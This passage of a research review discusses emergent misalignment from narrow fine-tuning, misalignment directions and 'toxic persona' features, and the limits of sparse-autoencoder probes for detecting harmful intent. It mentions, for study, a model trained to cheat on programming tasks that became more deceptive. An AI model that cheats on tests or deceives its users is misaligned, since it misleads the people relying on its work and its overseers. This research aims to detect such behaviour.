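Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that training a model on a narrow fault usually changes something broader. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's group concluded that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. If they are right, researchers who describe a model by its training task will often use labels that are too narrow.

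A result from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also fits this view. The researchers varied the schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run to see whether the model could learn the task while staying better behaved elsewhere. No strong run did so with a similar or lower training error. A narrow solution may still be possible, but those schedules did not reach one.

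Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But removing them during training also eliminated the narrow fault that the training was supposed to teach, and the model apparently did not learn it by another route. Nadaf tested this on one model with 14 billion parameters, so larger models might still learn the fault another way.

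Li and colleagues dispute that there is a single general direction. They fine-tuned the same model on different datasets and, for each dataset, extracted a direction associated with misaligned answers. The table gives average cosine similarities for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

| Pair of training datasets | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
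| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

They also removed directions from the activations of the model with bad medical training. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's misalignment direction increased them to 15.3 per cent. So even "misalignment" can be too broad a label, because one direction does not represent all its forms.

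Two directions can share a persona feature and still have low similarity. Suppose that both contain the same persona part, with length 1, and that each also has a part of length 3 from its own dataset. If all these parts are perpendicular, the cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. An SAE could separate out the shared part, even though the full directions would look almost unrelated. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code activated a different mix of features than bad advice did. A small shared part does not explain the increase to 15.3 per cent, though, because removing a mostly unrelated direction should have had little effect.

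The misbehaviour is also less general than "broad" suggests. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to cause less misbehaviour on test prompts that were further from the training data in the original model's activations (average rank correlation −0.73). Rewriting the training examples as code instead of advice, or the reverse, reduced misaligned answers by about half on average.

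In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. The paper found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, so a persona feature that indicates misalignment well in one set of models may not be reliable in another.

### A broad label that no single feature matched

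The reverse problem arises when researchers have a broad label and the SAE has no single feature that matches it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised, then tested the probes on other datasets with new disguises. Some harmless examples were difficult, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous instruction.

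An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used only one SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Probes that combined about 20 features fit it well, but did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

One explanation is that the SAE missed the concept or learned it badly. To test for lost information, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than a probe trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost something relevant.

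The other explanation is that "harmful intent" is several concepts inside the model, perhaps a mixture of danger, violence, suspicious wording and much else, weighted according to the judgement of whoever labelled the data. A probe limited to a few features cannot add up many small contributions the way an ordinary probe can. Under this explanation, the human label is broader than any of the features, and the SAE might be working correctly. The ordinary probe's success on new data shows that the mixture is consistent, but not that the model represents it as a single concept.

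Smith and colleagues suspected that several causes were at work. Neither their result nor the earlier evidence that models have both a general harm component and category-specific ones distinguishes between these causes. One reader suggested testing whether a model's features predict what it will do, such as refuse a request, instead of whether they match human labels, because the model's concept might differ slightly from the one in the dataset.

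Marks's more basic objection was that even an SAE that separated every concept perfectly might not improve a classifier, because a rule based on a few understandable concepts is not guaranteed to work better on new data. The test therefore checks that assumption more than it checks whether the SAE is complete. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is the sort of thing people need a tool to find, so a large gap still counts against SAEs in practice.

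The gap extended beyond harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the best method on one set of examples and tested it on another, first with only the standard methods as options and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse, although an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when there were few examples, unequal classes or wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

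In one of those tasks, the probe had to recognise mentions of a living room. The SAE had a feature for exactly that, but the probe also used one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the changed examples by 0.024. A probe can therefore rely partly on other features even when the SAE has one at the right level.

After these results, the DeepMind team reduced its work on SAEs but kept using them to explore data and suggest hypotheses. The team had used SAE features to discover, for example, that only the harmless training requests contained questions. Vetter and colleagues (2026) use SAEs in the same way, to find candidate features that they can then test with steering. Poor results as a classifier do not count against this use, because it does not require one feature for each human label.

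### New words for a model's concepts

If existing words are at the wrong level, researchers could invent new ones. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose *neologisms*, new words for human concepts that people want to teach a model or for model concepts that people need to learn. They argue that a good neologism should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. Rosch and colleagues used a similar compromise to explain the basic level, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim don't assume that the best level already has a name.

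As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. These examples show that a new word can give people control over a model. But people already understand length and variety, so the examples are weak evidence for the other half of the proposal, that people can learn a concept only the model has.

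"Toxic persona" is a modest example of a feature that had no name, since researchers found it first and named it afterward. The name still needs testing, like any other explanation. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, so "toxic" shouldn't be taken to cover every kind of bad answer.

### Does a missing label keep a feature hidden?

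A missing label hides a feature only from methods that depend on the label. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by asking a model questions and reading its answers. Wang and colleagues found the persona feature by looking for changes, and could refer to it by number until they had a name. Researchers can monitor, strengthen or remove a numbered feature without naming it.

In their search, they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it, an advantage that a real investigation might lack. To see how much this mattered, they ranked the features again using only 100 examples from each training dataset. The table compares the rankings for some of the ten important features.

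| Feature | Rank with test prompts | Rank with training data only |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

Someone who read the top 100 of 2.1 million features would therefore have come across the toxic persona without any test for misbehaviour, but they would still have had to recognise that it mattered. The ranking averaged results over nine datasets, eight of them bad advice, so it does not show that insecure code alone would have been enough to put the feature in the top 100.

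Tests of behaviour also depend on labels. Wang and colleagues' main test counted malicious or illegal answers as misaligned. A model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks scored zero for misalignment on this test, although it had become more deceptive in other tests. The toxic persona feature was also more active in that model, so in this case an internal feature could reveal a problem that the test missed because its label was too narrow.

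Comparing a model before and after training shows only what has changed, so it cannot reveal a harmful feature that was equally active in both. An SAE trained on the original model may also lack features that fine-tuning creates, or concepts too rare to be included in its dictionary. Some distinctions are hard to isolate with any examples, such as the one Marks mentions between a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what its user believes. People cannot easily build a contrast set that separates the two when they cannot tell which answers are right.

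Finding a feature is also not evidence that the model acts on it. Vetter and colleagues steered with 126 features chosen for sounding relevant, and only 25 caused broad misalignment. How much a feature's activation had changed did not predict its effect. Even successful steering shows only that a feature can cause misbehaviour at the chosen strength. Suppressing some of the features that caused the most misbehaviour in an aligned model did not reliably repair a misaligned one, so the misaligned model was probably relying on something else.
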